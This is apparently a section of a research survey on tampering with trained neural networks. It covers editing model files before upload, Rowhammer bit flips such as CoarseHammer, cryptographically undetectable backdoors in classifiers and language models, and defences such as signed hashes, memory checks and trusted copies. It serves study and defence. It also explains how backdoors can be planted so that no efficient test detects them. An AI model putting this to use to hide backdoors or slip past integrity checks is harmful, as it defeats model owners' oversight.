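The budgeted attack by Yu and colleagues can change every weight by up to 10%, which in VGG19 means about 20 million weights. Their swapping attack exchanges at least 400 pairs of weights in each of 8 to 16 of that network's matrices. An attacker who can only flip a few bits of memory can't make edits this large. For one who replaces the model file, the size of the edit hardly matters, because replacing the file rewrites every weight anyway.

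### Replacing the file

A trained network usually reaches its owner as a file. Duan and colleagues list cloud storage, shared repositories, packaged software and automated delivery systems among the places where someone could alter it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can publish a model without restriction on Hugging Face, a large public repository. An attacker could download a robust classifier, edit it and upload the result as an improved version. For the attack on all inputs of ResNet56, the attacker could even cite the accuracy figures as evidence of the improvement.

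The budgeted attack suits files that store weights precisely. In an 8-bit network, a 2% limit lets a weight move by one step only if its stored value has a magnitude of at least 50, and a 10% limit only if the magnitude is at least 10. Trained weights tend to cluster near zero, so many could not change at all. The attacker would do better to edit the full-precision file before the owner compresses it, though Yu and colleagues did not test whether the damage remains after compression.

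### Flipping bits in memory

Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak faster from the rows beside it, which flips some of their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program corrupt memory it has no permission to write to, such as another program's weights on a shared machine.

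The attacker can flip bits only in a sparse set of weak memory cells, and the chip determines where these cells are and in which direction they flip. The attacker first maps the weak cells, then gets the operating system to place the victim's data on them, and finally hammers. Manufacturers have added protections, such as refreshing the rows next to a heavily used one, but according to *ObfusBFA*, more elaborate hammering patterns bypass both this and error-correcting memory.

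*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents CoarseHammer, an attack designed to work despite the scarcity of weak cells. Compressed networks store most weights in 8 bits but keep a few small groups of numbers at higher precision, such as the biases of convolutional networks. Flipping a high bit of a bias shifts a whole channel of the network on every input. In six convolutional networks, five for images and one for spoken words, a flip in a typical group of biases caused a squared change in the scores 65 to 12,000 times as large as a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights. CoarseHammer can use a flip anywhere in these higher-precision groups, so the attacker needs to know the architecture but not the weights.

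With ideal placement of the flips, CoarseHammer reduced each of ten models to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. On a real machine with protected memory, the median attack reduced four language models to chance accuracy and cut ResNet50's accuracy from 96% to 21%. The attack destroys accuracy in general and does not target robustness, so an owner who checks a handful of labelled images will notice.

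A selective attack must flip particular bits. For a module with very few weak cells (0.01 per million bits) and 1 GiB of mapped memory, Abumandour and colleagues put the chance of flipping one exact bit at 0.26%. The chance of flipping at least one bit in CoarseHammer's targets was at least 95%. Ordinary modules have far more weak cells, with a median of 33 per million bits in a test of 40 modules that they cite. At that density, 1 GiB has about nine weak cells for every bit position within a 4 KiB page, the unit in which the operating system places data, so flipping one exact bit is feasible.

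Flipping several exact bits on one page is much harder. The single-image attack by Bai and colleagues needed about seven flips in ResNet18, all in the last-layer weights of two classes. Each class's weights fill 512 bytes, so the flips would usually fall on at most two pages, with at least four on one page. If weak cells lie at random, the chance that 1 GiB of memory contains a page with weak cells at four given positions is about 3 in 10 trillion. The attacker could search only among bits that can be flipped in the memory module, but would then probably have to accept a less precise edit.

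Even a few flips can do subtle damage. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites an attack that planted a hidden backdoor with one flip, and another that wrecked a language model of 8 billion weights with three. As the earlier duck example showed, one flip can also reduce how much an image must be altered to produce a wrong answer, without changing the original image's scores. An attacker could therefore conceivably use Rowhammer to reduce robustness, but the attacks described here are designed to cause wrong answers or general damage.

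### What a robustness test would reveal

Suppose the owner runs PGD on 10,000 images in ten equal classes and gets an average adversarial accuracy of 45%, the same as for VGG19. If one image loses its robustness, the average falls by 0.01 percentage points and the accuracy for its class falls by 0.1 percentage points. PGD uses random starting positions, so two tests of the same network could easily differ by that much.

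If one class fell from 45% to 0, the average across all ten classes would drop by 4.5 points, and an owner might attribute that to harmless rounding of the weights. A per-class report would show the damage, because one class would be at 0 while the other nine were unchanged.

The per-class test can use a small sample. For an intact class with 45% adversarial accuracy, the chance that PGD breaks all of 20 sampled images is 0.55²⁰, or about 6 in a million. For a class that starts at 25%, like the cats in Tian and colleagues' network, the chance is 0.3%, so naturally weak classes need larger samples or an earlier result for comparison.

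Finding a single fragile image is much harder. VGG19 already failed on about 5,500 of 10,000 images before any attack, so one more failure is hard to notice unless the owner has kept a list of which images were robust. The list also has to include the target image, and the attacker may have chosen one the owner has never seen.

Side effects could still reveal the edit. If the edit makes 1 in 1,000 other robust images fragile, a test of 4,500 previously robust images has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 36%. The missing measurements of side effects therefore matter to the owner as well as the attacker.

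### Hashes, memory checks and trusted copies

The available checks cover different moments in a model's life:

| Check | Edit to the stored file | Flips after loading | Edit before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of the file | detects any change | misses it | misses it |
| Checks of weights in memory | detects it if the reference values are clean | detects it in the parts covered | misses it |
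| Robustness test by class | detects damage to a whole label | same, if run on the live network | detects damage to a whole label |
| Robustness test by input | detects damage to tested inputs | same, if run on the live network | hard to interpret without earlier results |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | detects any change | detects it if the owner compares live weights | detects it only if the copy is older than the edit |

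A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Comparing fingerprints therefore catches a 0.1% edit as reliably as a 10% edit. It also catches swapped weights, which detectors that sort the weights miss. The publisher should sign the hash with a private key, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace an unsigned hash posted beside it.

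A valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since someone signed it. If the attacker tampered with the model before that, the sabotaged file passes the signature check. Compressing or converting a model produces a new file that needs a new signature, so each of these steps gives an insider another opportunity to tamper with the model before it is signed.

Once the program has loaded the file, the owner has to check the weights in memory. *ObfusBFA* reviews methods that do this while the network runs. One keeps a two-bit checksum for each group of weights, another protects only the most significant bits, and others hash only the layers most vulnerable to bit flips. These shortcuts suit attacks that make a few large changes. Some 2% edits spread over the whole network could escape them, because such edits mostly alter low-order bits and the layers that matter most for accuracy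 may not be the ones that matter most for robustness. Fuller checks take more time, and two of the reviewed defences already add 9% to 10% to computation or running time on CIFAR-10.

Weight checks also do not cover the program that runs the network. One attack in the same review flips a single bit in a shared mathematics library and corrupts every network that uses it.

PARDEF, the defence by Duan and colleagues, stores the weights in an error-correcting code. When the program loads the file, PARDEF repairs small changes and rejects the file if the changes are larger. But an attacker who knows how the blocks are built could re-encode the edited weights, because an error-correcting code is not a signature. Duan and colleagues counted only wrong answers on unmodified images, so an attack that removed all robustness without changing the answers on those images would appear in their tests to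 have failed completely.

With a trusted copy, the owner can see which weights changed and by how much. The owner can also run both networks on every input. Both give the unmodified cat the same label, but the edited network labels the altered cat "dog" while the trusted one still labels it "cat". This catches the attack when it is used, even if no earlier test included that picture, but it doubles the computation. DeepDyve, a defence that needs less computation and uses a separate checker network, flagged more than 96% of inputs after CoarseHammer but could not restore the correct labels.

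### Training against weight changes

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, divide defences for deployed networks into those that check a fingerprint and those that make the network tolerate altered weights. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, take the second approach. Their training looks for

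min over w of the average of [ max over a in S of loss(w + a) ]

where w stands for the weights, a for a change to them and S for the set of allowed changes. By robustness they mean that the network stays accurate on ordinary inputs after someone changes its weights. An attack on adversarial robustness keeps that loss low, so there is no direct reason to expect this training to prevent it.

A defence against the attacks by Yu and colleagues would need to put the adversarial loss inside the brackets. Robust weight perturbation, the training method described earlier, does something similar, but it is an open question whether it also makes the finished network harder to sabotage.

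Zhang and colleagues also show that an owner cannot judge this kind of resistance by adding random noise to the weights, because a network that tolerates noise well may have no protection against a chosen edit. Using a linear approximation, they estimate that in a network with 20 million weights, a random change typically raises the loss only about 0.02% as much as the worst change of the same length.

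Liu and Chen protect language models without retraining by mixing the activations, so that no single large activation can amplify a flipped weight. Their method covers the 8-bit weights of the linear layers but not the normalisation weights, which are among CoarseHammer's targets in language models. They too measure the quality of the model's ordinary output.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

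A signature doesn't help when the supplier is the attacker, so the owner has to rely on testing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing can fail too.

A dishonest training algorithm can plant a backdoor with a secret key, as in the loan example. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from one trained honestly.

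Suppose the honest algorithm always produces perfectly robust classifiers. The dishonest one then produces a classifier that looks just as robust, although every input has an adversarial example. Any efficient test that passed the robust classifiers and failed this one would distinguish them, which contradicts undetectability. The argument applies to PGD and to any efficient test invented later.

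Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions. The first takes any existing classifier and adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the circuit changes the classifier's answer. Nobody can forge a signature without the key. The construction requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The change is guaranteed to be undetectable only to a tester who can query the network but not inspect it. An owner who opens the file might notice the extra circuit but still could not find an input that activates it.

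The second construction withstands full inspection of the weights, but only for a special kind of network. This network has one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights, and training sets only the output weights. The attacker draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Moving an input along that direction shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(t + π) = −cos t, every unit's output changes sign, and so does the score that decides between the two labels. Detecting the secret direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. A similar construction for one layer of ReLU units relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

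In the cosine construction, the same secret change works on every input, so anyone who sees one picture before and after the change can work out the key. These backdoors also make all inputs vulnerable, rather than only a chosen input or label. The proofs compare the network with others that honest training might have produced, so an owner who already has the honest version of this network could still see that the weights differ.

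### Later replies

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than those the key provides. The same search must also work on honestly trained networks of this kind, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. These networks are therefore not robust even without the backdoor. The signature construction does not have this problem.

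Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability, which holds even against unlimited computing power, up to a small probability of error. Their proof covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed, random layer that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. But their backdoor produces adversarial examples in which a large change to the input barely changes the output, so it does not make an input fragile in the sense used here.

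*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the original idea to more kinds of network. It covers any training method followed by obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical and that even networks without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits.

Choudhary and colleagues plant backdoors in pretrained image classifiers by adding a sparse signal to the final fully connected layers and covering it with random noise. Under the sparse PCA assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the original network with only the noise added. The guarantee does not apply if the owner can compare the network with a trusted copy of the original. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. The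 proof assumes that the noise alone does not change the original network's answers. If so, a drop of several points would distinguish the backdoored network from the noise-only one, so the guarantee may be weaker at practical sizes than the theorem suggests.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that secrecy of this kind is impossible when the attacker acts only through the labels of poisoned training data. In that case the network learned the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many such examples can learn it by repeating the training. The result does not cover attackers who write to the weights or tamper with the randomness used in training, so it does not rule out secrecy for the attacks in this field.

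### Protection without detection

An owner can require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers, because their second construction changes only those. A little extra training on clean data may not help, because they show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but cannot be changed by gradient steps.

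Another proposed defense, smoothing, averages the network's output over many noisy copies of each input. The averaged output barely changes when the input moves by much less than the noise, whatever the attacker did to the weights. But the owner has to know how large the attacker's input changes can be, and stronger noise lowers accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 attacks, accuracy would drop a lot. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 moves a picture by 1.74 in straight-line distance. To cover every such change, standard smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of roughly 1 in each pixel value, which is the whole range from black to full brightness.
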